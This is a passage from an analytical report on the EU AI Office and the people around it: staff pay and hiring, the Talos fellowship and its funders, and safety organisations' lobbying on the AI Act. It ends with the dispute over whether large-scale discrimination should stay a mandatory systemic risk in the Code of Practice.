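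A married recruit with two children would take home about €6,500. A single person without the expatriation allowance would get just under €4,000. The allowance is for people who are not Belgian and have not lived or worked in Belgium in the previous five years, so a safety researcher already working at a Brussels think tank can receive €805 a month less than someone arriving from Berlin.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that this is a good salary for most people in Europe, but that such salaries "don't compete" with what AI experts can command. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, including shares. At the exchange rate Transformer used, $1 million is about €850,000, or about twelve times the grade 14 recruit's salary before deductions. Not every safety researcher could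 get such an offer, but those who could are among the people the Office most needs.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a more realistic competitor. In recent years it has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 before tax. British tax is much heavier than the tax the EU charges its staff, so somebody at the bottom of that range takes home about as much as the recruit in Brussels. A senior researcher would take home far more in London. EU pay is therefore least competitive for the experienced people who could train the rest of the unit.

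### Slow hiring and the six-year limit

Pay might matter less if the Commission hired faster. Technology specialists had until 27 March 2024 to apply in its first round. On 12 December, the Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) said that recruitment from the March calls was still under way, so some applicants had waited more than eight months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited.

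The 2026 call has a similar problem. The Commission will consult its database of applicants whenever a vacancy appears, so someone who applied by the September deadline might start in January 2027 or in December. This saves the Commission from issuing a new call for each post, but it is almost useless to a researcher with another offer unless someone in the unit tells them informally where they stand.

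The six-year limit takes effect later but harms the Office more, because specialists have to leave just when they know the providers and their models well. Someone who started in early 2025 must leave by early 2031 unless they win a competition or find a temporary post. EU agencies can offer contract agents indefinite contracts, but the AI Office is not an agency and cannot do so under the contracts it uses.

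Some turnover is healthy in a field where knowledge dates quickly, and many researchers would not plan to spend six years in one job anyway. It is harder to defend asking someone with a mortgage and a better-paid alternative to accept an initial contract of only one year, a nine-month probation if the terms are the same as for the legal post, and no prospect of a permanent job. People who believe strongly in the work will accept these terms more readily than others, which gives the safety community an advantage in filling the posts.

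The shortage of Europeans with the right skills makes these problems more serious. Faster hiring would bring in more of the people who apply, but it would not increase the number who are qualified.

### The advice to apply

Much of the encouragement to apply comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often choose careers on that basis. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the world's most serious risks. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit in the movement, lists the AI Office as an employer on its job board (80,000 Hours' *European Union, European AI Office*). Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised the July 2026 call as a chance for "direct high impact on an important cause" and described the job as a post in the safety unit, though recruits may equally end up in the compliance unit.

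The main argument for applying to the AI Office is that it has legal powers, which the Future of Life Institute stressed on artificialintelligenceact.eu in 2024. The Institute also expected the Office's methods to influence regulators elsewhere. But someone who joined in summer 2024 had to wait two years before the Office could use most of its legal powers.

More practical advice came from the forum post *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), which drew on career conversations with dozens of people and urged newcomers to learn how the EU works first. Its author often met people who wanted to enter EU policy without knowing the basics of Brussels or what people there were discussing. The post also suggested jobs in technology diplomacy, which could include work on international AI summits. Specialists who follow this advice may be less accomplished as scientists than those who stay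 in a laboratory, but they are more likely to persuade Commission officials to accept a finding in a meeting.

### From the EU Tech Policy Fellowship to Talos

In 2022 Training for Good, an effective altruist organisation, created a fellowship for EU citizens who wanted to work on regulating technology, especially AI and cybersecurity. Its *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022) describes a six-week online study group, with about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion each week, followed by a week of training in Brussels.

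Fellows then took one of two tracks. Some spent about three months at a host organisation, such as The Future Society or the Centre for European Policy Studies, usually on a stipend of €1,250 to €1,750 a month. The others got a month's support while they applied for jobs at the Commission, in party politics or elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the fellowship's first year.

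Training for Good later became Talos Network and renamed the programme the Talos Fellowship. Fellows now join an eight-week study group and a week-long summit in Brussels, and can go on to a paid placement of four to six months. Commission and Parliament officials have attended the summits, as have policy staff from AI companies. Non-Europeans can now apply, but there is a "strong preference" for EU citizens because many of the most useful jobs require citizenship, according to the Effective Altruism board.

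Talos Network (2024) reported that applications for its fellowship rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 round. It expected to take 35 to 40 fellows over two rounds at that time, and now takes about 50 a year. A newer programme, for people with at least ten years' experience, addresses the shortage of senior candidates more directly. It pays €5,000 a month, a little more than the grade 14 recruit takes home, though fellows may owe national tax on it.

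The money has come mostly from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The advert *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead* named it as the main funder, and Talos Network later confirmed that it had supplied most of the network's budget, which Talos projected at €2.5 million for 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a further grant of $129,000, about a twentieth of that. Talos usually pays for the placements itself, so a think tank gets a researcher for several months at little cost. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) describes this arrangement from the host's side.

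### How far to trust the placement figures

Talos Network says that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles "directly contributing" to advanced AI policy and safety. In a later job advert, it reported 130 alumni and a share of "over 70%", but described the roles as ones that "directly shape AI safety policy", which is a stronger claim.

There is no particular reason to think that Talos invented these numbers, and outsiders could look people up in its published alumni network. But the categories are loose and include think tanks, the British institute and AI safety groups such as Apollo Research. Talos does not say how many alumni work at the AI Office, or whether a placement that it paid for counts as a role. Mason-Williams, in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, describes organising events for fellows in London and writing a research paper on AI policy, which are worthwhile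 activities but not jobs in an EU institution.

Fundraising claims can also overstate alumni's roles. In 2024 Talos told donors that its alumni included "a co-chair" of a working group on the Code of Practice. The five chairs were all senior figures, and none is an obvious graduate of an early-career fellowship, so Talos probably meant a vice-chair.

Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of the training's effect, because Talos accepts only a few per cent of applicants and they were likely to do well anyway. To measure that effect, Talos would have to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and it has published no such comparison. Talos also cites an 80,000 Hours survey of safety organisations in 2025, which ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy staff. The ranking is useful evidence that employers like its graduates, but those employers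 belong to the same AI safety community as Talos.

One reader of the fundraising appeal asked whether fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people who would otherwise have been hired. The difference could be small at a think tank with many good applicants, but large for a post at the AI Office that would otherwise stay empty for months.

### One community inside a regulator

Talos openly seeks "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously" and places them where governments make decisions about AI. Its predecessor aimed more specifically to help effective altruists play an important role in European technology policy. Someone who does not share these priorities could fairly worry that staff with the same training and friends might spend too much time on loss of control and too little on discrimination, without anyone deciding they should. In a unit of 38, four such people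 would be about a tenth of the staff. The main funder of their fellowship also supports groups that lobby the Office.

The strongest defence of the fellowships is that they cannot put anyone on the Commission's staff. Fellows who apply face the same tests, interviews and conflict-of-interest rules as other applicants, and once they join, the EU pays them. Contract agents also work under officials or temporary staff, who can overrule them. The obvious alternative is to hire people with experience of frontier models from the companies themselves, but former employees may have friends, shares or future jobs there. Not all fellows go to safety organisations, either. Talos has placed some at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies.

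This answer works well for contract agents but less well for placements inside public bodies, where a private donor may pay someone who works alongside officials. Talos wants more of these placements but has found that some institutions hesitate to accept people funded by a single American donor, so it asked for €200,000 from other sources. Having more donors would make a placement easier to accept, but the question of whether outsiders should pay for staff at a regulator at all would remain. The Commission could avoid the difficulty by paying such people itself and publishing where they came from.

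## Safety organisations that work on EU policy

Several of the safety organisations that now advise, criticise or work for the AI Office were active in EU policy years before the Commission set it up in January 2024. The Future Society joined the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbyists, in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute hired its first EU staff in 2021. The AI Act seems to have drawn most of these groups to Brussels, and the Office then changed what they worked on. Most have only a few people working on EU policy, and a small number of donors fund them.

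| Organisation | Start of EU work | Base | Staff | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Comments on the Commission's 2020 white paper; first EU staff in 2021 | United States, with EU staff | Two on the EU team in January 2022 | Vitalik Buterin |
| The Future Society | On the register since September 2018 | Boston | Four people on EU policy in 2024, or 2 FTE | Five contributors in 2023 |
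| Centre for Future Generations | Operating since March 2022 | Brussels since September 2023 | 35 FTE in 2025, across four technologies | Dreamery and Tanka foundations |
| Pour Demain | July 2024 at the latest | Switzerland | Unclear | Unclear |

The staff figures are not directly comparable, because the Centre for Future Generations counts everyone it employs and the two American groups count only people who work on EU policy. (An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one full-time job, however many people share it.)

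### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the institute commented on the Commission's white paper on AI before there was a draft Act. In 2021 it received its largest known gift, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and hired its first two EU employees.

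Those employees were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat in Iraq, and Risto Uuk, who had researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. In a forum discussion in January 2022, they named two priorities for Europe: reducing the "(existential) risk" from increasingly powerful AI, and regulating autonomous weapons. They had been in touch with several national governments, including those of Sweden, Estonia and France, but said their team was too small to cover many more. They were already recruiting a third colleague.

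The Future of Life Institute lobbies through position papers and meetings, but it also explains the law to the public. It runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has the full text of the Act and a tool that helps companies check their duties. Risto Uuk's newsletter on the Act has over 50,000 subscribers, according to his staff profile at the Institute. Far fewer people work on AI safety, so most subscribers presumably want a guide to the law, whether or not they share the Institute's fears.

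In November 2025 the Institute advertised a post in Brussels to lead its work on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, with a salary of €75,000 to €135,000 a year. The grade 14 contract agent described in the previous section has a basic salary of about €60,000, though EU staff pay much less tax.

### The case for covering general-purpose models

In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the national governments' negotiations on the Act, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to their draft. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that the draft at that time suggested exempting such systems altogether.

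Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, spoke against the exemption by video link at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. He wanted developers of general-purpose systems to comply with Article 15 of the draft, which covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He argued that an exemption would shift liability from the American or Chinese firms that owned the systems to the European companies that used them.

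Other speakers also wanted broader coverage. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, compared these systems to chemicals, whose makers remain responsible even when they don't know how customers will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the Act assumed one system, one type of risk and one user, and that reality would be different. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it made more sense to assess a system once, at the large company selling it, than at many smaller European firms. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

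Jones also lists Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, among those who agreed. But in the remark he quotes, Chander wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights before each use. Her demand was compatible with Tegmark's, which concerned developers rather than users.

Two months after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute published its full argument, with draft articles, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The Institute argued that other companies can build several hundred products on one large language model, so a single flaw in the model can spread to all of them. It said those companies cannot see enough of the model to understand its risks, and that making them responsible would burden small European firms with a task that might be impossible. It wanted the law to put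 the main duties on the developer, who can best foresee how people will use or misuse the model. It also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default, because software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws.

Its draft articles can be compared with the law that lawmakers adopted two years later:

| The Institute's proposal, May 2022 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Every system meets the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk only |
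| Developers assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks | Developers assess and mitigate systemic risks, for models with systemic risk only |
| Developers give safety information to users and others in the supply chain | Developers give information to businesses that build on the model |
| Developers register their systems in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models above the compute threshold |
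| An outside body helps to assess each system before it goes on sale | No such requirement in the Act, but the Code of Practice asks for outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |

Lawmakers accepted the Institute's main principle, that the developer of a general-purpose model has duties of its own. They applied it differently, reserving the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The Institute did not propose the compute threshold, although its paper included a graph of the computation used to train well-known systems.

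The Institute wrote very little in this paper about existential risk, its first priority. Its examples included a model's bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data and extremist content. The example closest to the safety field's usual concerns was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. These were sensible arguments to put to lawmakers, since someone who dismisses talk of extinction can still accept them. They also gave the Institute common ground with groups like ALLAI.

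The emphasis had changed by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with AI pioneers' warnings about the "safety threat from advanced AI". ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and it was easier to say such things to politicians. The Institute also had to defend the Act against companies that wanted to weaken it, and its *Save the EU AI Act* newsletter took its title from that campaign.

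The Institute says that Uuk "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. That seems fair if one takes "contributed" literally. The Institute got involved early and supplied draft text, and it noted that Axel Voss had included a version of its recommendation on defining these systems in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. But Voss may have reached the idea independently, and the Institute took much of its argument about small businesses from a paper by ALLAI. Lawmakers would probably have had to deal with general-purpose models after ChatGPT anyway, but the Institute and its allies had already given them a developed argument about who should be responsible.

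### The Future Society and its donors

The Future Society is an American non-profit that develops and promotes rules for AI, from laws to voluntary company policies. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the organisation's entry in the Transparency Register, lists its first registration as 11 September 2018, more than two and a half years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

In September 2024 four of the organisation's people, including its director for European AI governance, spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on EU policy. It gave the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office, though its staff may have worked elsewhere.

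The Future Society writes memos on fairly technical parts of the Act, such as regulatory sandboxes and Europe's capacity to test models, and holds an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. It also argues for regulation in terms that appeal to people who care more about growth. *Why does the GPAI Code of Practice matter to Europe* (Moës, 2024), written while the experts were drafting the Code, calls the Code "a boon for responsible AI innovation".

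Its effect on particular provisions is harder to trace than the Future of Life Institute's. In March 2024 it discussed the set-up of the AI Office with an adviser to Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, but the Commission had already adopted the decision founding the Office. Its most visible result is that one of its people, Nicolas Moës, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, though this reflects his standing more than the success of a proposal.

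The register entry also includes the major contributions that The Future Society received in 2023, when it had a budget of €1.99 million:

| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

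The five contributions come to €1.92 million, or 96% of the budget. The percentages are approximate, because The Future Society also says that sponsors of the Athens Roundtable provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue. Either its income was larger than its budget or some of this money was counted twice.

If DALHAP stopped giving, The Future Society would have to replace more than a third of its budget. There may be more or fewer than five people behind the money, since the Silicon Valley Community Foundation largely passes on gifts from individual donors. The Future Society told the register that it represents only its own interests. Donors can decide which groups survive, though they do not necessarily choose those groups' positions.

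In 2023 the Future of Life Institute paid nearly a fifth of the costs of another organisation that approaches the same officials about the same law. An official who hears similar advice from both should not treat it as two fully independent opinions.

### The Centre for Future Generations and Arq

Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, launched the Centre for Future Generations in March 2021, originally as the International Center for Future Generations. It started work from Rotterdam a year later and opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, according to its *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023). It then grew from a handful of staff to almost 40 experts and fellows in twelve months, according to its *Introducing CFG*.

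The Centre for Future Generations spent €7.28 million in 2025, more than three and a half times The Future Society's 2023 budget. But it also works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and proposals to cool the climate by reflecting sunlight. Its *Advanced AI* page listed eight people on its AI team, perhaps a quarter of its staff.

The Centre's first money came from two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, which agreed to cover its basic costs for five years. Dreamery is part of Schuurman's philanthropy and has also supported pro-European and pro-climate political parties, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Funding principles* page discloses. The Centre's early donors were European, but it relied on no more donors than its American counterparts did. Its income in 2025 was €5.58 million, and it covered the rest of its spending with €1.7 million from its reserves. The Centre's *Annual Report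 2025* (2026) describes a plan to find more donors and stay at about its present size.

Much of the Centre's work is imagining what may happen and proposing institutions to deal with it. Its best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", a large public laboratory modelled on the European particle-physics centre near Geneva. Petropoulos and Reddel used the proposal in their article on the Lead Scientific Adviser. They suggested that if the Commission could not recruit outside scientists, the Office should keep to regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to the new laboratory.

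In its annual report, the Centre says that its January 2025 blueprint for such a laboratory helped move the idea to the top of the EU's agenda. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already proposed a CERN for AI in July 2024, so the blueprint may have added detail and publicity but did not introduce the idea to her. A smaller result that is easier to check is that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report refers to the Centre's work on how AI might affect jobs.

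The Centre also worked with RAND on *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which calls for the EU to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Two of the eleven authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Maksym Andriushchenko, joined the Scientific Panel six months later. Neither worked for the Centre or RAND, but the same researchers often meet through such collaborations.

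By June 2026 the board of the Centre for Future Generations had moved its whole advanced AI portfolio into a new foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel. It did so because the subject "warrants its own dedicated institutional home", according to the Centre's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The Centre says it will keep working on AI, but at least Reddel, Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos have left for Arq. Arq is financially independent, and it is not publicly clear who funds it.

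Juijn and Petropoulos soon published *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story about a Commission official who cannot persuade her bosses to take AI seriously. Juijn said in Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that he wanted the story to "wake up the European continent". He and Petropoulos write in *Europe 2031* that Arq paid for expenses such as the website and translation, while most of the writers worked in their free time. The story is as much about Europe's weakness in AI as about catastrophe. The writers want a stronger Europe partly so that it can reduce the risks of AI "from a position of strength".

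### Pour Demain

Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank that works on technology policy at national, European and international level. Unlike the researchers who run many safety organisations, its EU lead on AI, Jimmy Farrell, came from the EU institutions and lobbying. He worked on the AI Act for the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee. He had also been a public affairs consultant who worked closely with industry, according to the OECD's profile *Jimmy Farrell*.

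Pour Demain's method is close to that of the Future of Life Institute. On 3 July 2024, four weeks before the AI Office invited people to help with the Code of Practice, Pour Demain's Farrell and the Future of Life Institute's Tekla Emborg published a joint guide to the Code. The guide is the easiest part of Pour Demain's EU work to trace, though nobody can say how many participants it helped. There are no public figures for Pour Demain's EU staff or donors, so it is impossible to say whether it depends on the same few funders as the other organisations.

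### Groups based elsewhere

Some groups work on EU policy alongside that of other governments. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) registered as an EU lobbyist in May 2024 and listed the Code of Practice as an interest. One of its researchers then helped write the Code, and GovAI is now a subcontractor under the Commission's safety tender.

SaferAI, based in France, works under the same contract and also campaigns for strict enforcement. Apollo Research, in London, mainly tests models, with EU policy as a sideline. Its clearest link with the AI Office is through the Scientific Panel.

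ControlAI is a campaign also based in London. In late 2023 it opposed attempts to exempt the most capable models from the Act, but it is better known for persuading British politicians to support binding rules on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It is the weakest example of a group that the AI Office might have drawn to Brussels, because its main EU campaign ended before the Office existed.

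Two think tanks with broader interests also work on these rules. The Berlin think tank interface studies many areas of technology policy. Its *From Code to Compliance* argued that the Code's success now depended on the AI Office, which had to build up its own staff and find a way to keep the Code up to date. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, also works on subjects such as public services and biometrics. It shares the safety groups' interest in outside evaluation, but because of a general concern about accountability, so its support is useful to them as a more independent opinion.

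### What drew them to EU policy

Three events could explain why so many groups took up EU policy: the AI Act negotiations (April 2021 to December 2023), the release of ChatGPT (November 2022) and the creation of the AI Office (January 2024). Judging by the dates, the negotiations are the most likely cause for the earliest groups, except The Future Society, which was already working on EU policy before April 2021.

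The Future of Life Institute published a position paper on 4 August 2021, less than four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its first recommendations included a ban on AI that manipulates people against their interests, according to the institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Six days later, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). Two of its six authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, are now on the Scientific Panel. Their interest in the Act predates the AI Office.

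ChatGPT probably affected what these groups said, and who listened, more than whether they came to Brussels. Specialists were already debating how to regulate general-purpose AI when it was released. Shortly before the release, Brakel discussed the subject with Kilian Gross of the Commission, the MEP Brando Benifei and Jenny Brennan of the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022). DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* calls the release a turning point, and it was one for public attention.

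The Future Society offers better evidence that ChatGPT mattered. In its register entry, it says that "as of 2023" it focuses on advanced AI systems. The timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT, but the hardest negotiations over the Act also took place that year, and the organisation does not say which prompted the change. Its recorded meetings with commissioners' advisers fit either explanation. One in August 2022 was about strategic foresight, and three in autumn 2023 were about the Act.

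GovAI's registration is the strongest evidence that the AI Office led organisations to register, since it came four months after the Commission created the Office. GovAI's entry mentions the Code, but organisations can update their entries, so it may not have done so when GovAI registered. The Future Society's entry also mentions the Code, although that organisation registered six years before the experts started writing the Code. GovAI may have registered because of the Code, or it may have registered because it needed to be on the register to meet certain officials, and added the Code later.

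The AI Office's influence on the Centre for Future Generations is harder to judge. The Centre's founders launched it a month before the Commission proposed the Act, so they were not responding to ChatGPT or the Office. It opened its Brussels headquarters four months before the Commission created the Office, but the founders may have expected the Office, because Parliament had called for one in its negotiating position in June 2023. Most of the Centre's growth came in 2024, when the Office was starting up and a new Commission was about to take over. The Centre linked its plans to the new legislative term, and it was also expanding its work on other technologies.

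The AI Office changed what existing groups worked on. The Future Society's meetings in 2024 were about implementing the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute commented on the planned Scientific Panel in November 2024 and a year later was recruiting someone to work on enforcement. SaferAI and GovAI now do paid work for the Office. Groups that had spent years arguing for the law had good reason to stay, because a weak regulator could undo much of what they had won.

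Funding may instead explain some of these dates. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift the year it expanded to the EU, and the Centre for Future Generations could open because Schuurman was willing to fund it. A group may see from a proposed law where it could be useful, but it still needs money to pay staff.

### Whether staff and money moved towards the EU

It is a further question whether organisations elsewhere in Europe gave up other work for EU policy. Growth in Brussels does not answer it, because new donations could have paid for new people. The available evidence mostly points to growth:

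- **Annual reports.** The Centre for Future Generations spent more in 2025 than it received, but it took the difference from savings and kept its work on other technologies.
- **Job advertisements.** The Future of Life Institute advertised extra EU posts in January 2022 and November 2025. An advert does not show whether the employer cut a post elsewhere.
- **Grant records.** The Future Society's contributions show who paid for its work in 2023. They do not show what those donors would otherwise have funded, or how much of the money went on Europe.
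- **Founders' statements.** Schuurman and de Groot wanted public oversight of new technologies, and by 2023 their organisation described its focus as the European Union. They were building something new, so there was little to move except an office from Rotterdam to Brussels.

Pour Demain and SaferAI are the most likely to have shifted effort to Brussels from other work, since both could have concentrated on politics in their own countries. But neither is known to have cut national work or technical research to do more in Brussels. The same is true of GovAI and Apollo Research, whose EU work often uses skills and results that they also need for their work for other governments or AI companies.

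Job moves were more visible than changes in organisations' direction. Farrell moved from Parliament to Pour Demain. Uuk joined the Future of Life Institute after supporting research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit. Both were already working on EU policy, so their new employers gained expertise without taking anyone away from technical safety research.

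The register is little help in measuring a shift in money. According to LobbyFacts, groups that represent no commercial interests have not had to declare their lobbying spending since September 2021. They still declare their total budgets, major contributions and the time their staff spend on EU affairs. The register therefore shows that The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time people working on the EU in 2024, but not what they cost or whether the organisation had taken that money from other work. Finding out would require several years of accounts broken down by region, and a donor willing to say which proposals it had turned down.

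## Digital-rights groups and safety groups

Digital-rights organisations were working in Brussels long before most safety organisations arrived. The two groups want different things from the same law, because digital-rights organisations focus on harm that AI does to people now, while safety organisations focus on severe harm that more capable models could cause. The difference mattered most in March 2025, when the experts drafting the Code of Practice removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every provider must assess. Two safety organisations joined the protests, although people from the safety field had helped to write the draft.

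### What each side wants from the law

While lawmakers negotiated the AI Act, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch campaigned mainly against particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public places and software that predicts who will commit a crime. Article 19 concentrates on free expression, and BEUC represents Europe's consumer organisations. Many of the people these groups want to protect, such as benefit claimants, migrants and passers-by whose faces are scanned, never chose to use an AI system.

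In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), Laura Lázaro Cabrera, Laura Caroli and David Evan Harris apply this thinking to general-purpose models. Lázaro Cabrera works at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, and Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The three argue that models pick up prejudice from their training data, so discrimination is "near-inevitable" unless someone looks for it and corrects it. Some popular models were trained on data that contained child sexual abuse material, and people have used such models to build apps that "undress" real adults and children in photographs. The three want the duty to fall on providers, because often only the provider can inspect and clean the training data. They stress that these harms are "not theoretical or long-term existential risks".

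Safety organisations put more weight on how severe a harm could be and whether it could be reversed. A regulator can order a company to fix a biased hiring tool, but nobody can recall a pathogen. The first kind of harm may also be hard to reverse, for example when a family wrongly loses its benefits for years. If governments wait for proof of an extreme danger, it may come too late to help. The Code includes a version of this argument. Under its precautionary principle, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers should take account of where AI research is heading, particularly when science cannot yet fully assess a risk.

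Safety organisations also deny that they care only about the future. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute pointed to plane crashes in which nobody could overrule the autopilot. He called these "AI safety failures today" and warned that "harms might become worse" as systems grow more powerful, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report on the Institute's lobbying.

### The charge of distraction

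The same report mentioned a worry that the Institute's focus on unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. Critics of the safety field often add that talk of extinction benefits large AI companies, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and can lead to rules that only they can afford to follow.

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in its comments on the Code's third draft, *EU AI Act*, objected to the cost of the draft's main list of systemic risks, which it said would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It wanted companies to be able to focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

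Safety organisations can fairly answer the charge that they serve large companies by pointing to their record in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute spent years arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models, and NEWS.am noted that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side of the institute's arguments. The compute threshold also places the heaviest duties on a small number of developers, most of them large. The worry that safety warnings divert attention from other subjects is harder to answer, because officials have limited time and a warning can crowd out other subjects whether or not it is sincere. The dispute over the Code's list of risks shows how far that happened in one important case.

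### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divided risks into two tiers. Every signatory would have to treat five "selected" risks as systemic:

- offensive hacking;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- large-scale, harmful manipulation;
- large-scale, illegal discrimination;
- loss of human oversight.

A tier below these, "additional risks for consideration", included surveillance, breaches of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories committed to considering these risks but could decide whether to treat them as systemic. Corporate Europe Observatory says this split was new in the second draft, while Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say the first draft already had two tiers.

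Google and Microsoft then sent lobbying papers to national governments, asking in identical words for assessment of the risk of large-scale discrimination to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory took the shared wording as evidence that the two competitors had coordinated in detail. They may have copied a trade association's text, which would also be a form of coordination.

The third draft, in March 2025, did what they had asked and moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Providers needed to select these risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of their models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 pointed out that providers would decide what was foreseeable.

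| Text | Large-scale discrimination | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Mandatory | Provider must consider them | Mandatory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |
| Final text, July 2025 | Provider must consider it | Provider must consider them | Mandatory |

Discrimination was the only one of the five to lose its mandatory status. According to *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025), the first draft named disinformation as a systemic risk, but the second mentioned only manipulation, with election interference as an example. Harmful manipulation stayed mandatory in the third draft, so rights groups kept part of what they wanted on elections.

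### The argument over the legal definition

The companies' lobbying is one explanation for the change, and the wording of the Act is another. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters understood this to exclude harms that do not come from a model's advanced abilities. An older, weaker model can insult a minority as well as a new one can, but would be much less help in attacking a power grid. The second draft had described discrimination as a matter of models' "propensities", which made it easy to rule out once the drafters applied the capability test strictly.

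CDT Europe set out the opposing case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a recital gives bias and loss of privacy as examples. CDT Europe argued that a model used in thousands of products can spread an existing harm on a new scale, whether or not the harm depends on an advanced ability. It also argued from the drafters' own criterion, citing research suggesting that larger models can understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it.

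The drafters had also said that other laws were better suited to the optional risks. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules for AI systems.** A product built on a risky model may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, its maker may be unable to fix a flaw in the model underneath.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
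- **The Digital Markets Act.** It does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.
- **The EU's data-protection law.** Whether it applies to a given model depends on whether the model is anonymous, which regulators judge case by case.

Statements by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that its R1 model used too little computation to reach the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because so many people use it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that, under the March draft of the Code, DeepSeek could then sign and do nothing about the bias that testers had already found in R1.

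The drafters have the better argument about the definition, because "specific to" is hard to explain away, but CDT Europe is more persuasive about the gaps. Its evidence on dialect also suggests that some discrimination might meet the drafters' own test. If so, providers should at least have to investigate before ruling it out.

### The protests of March 2025

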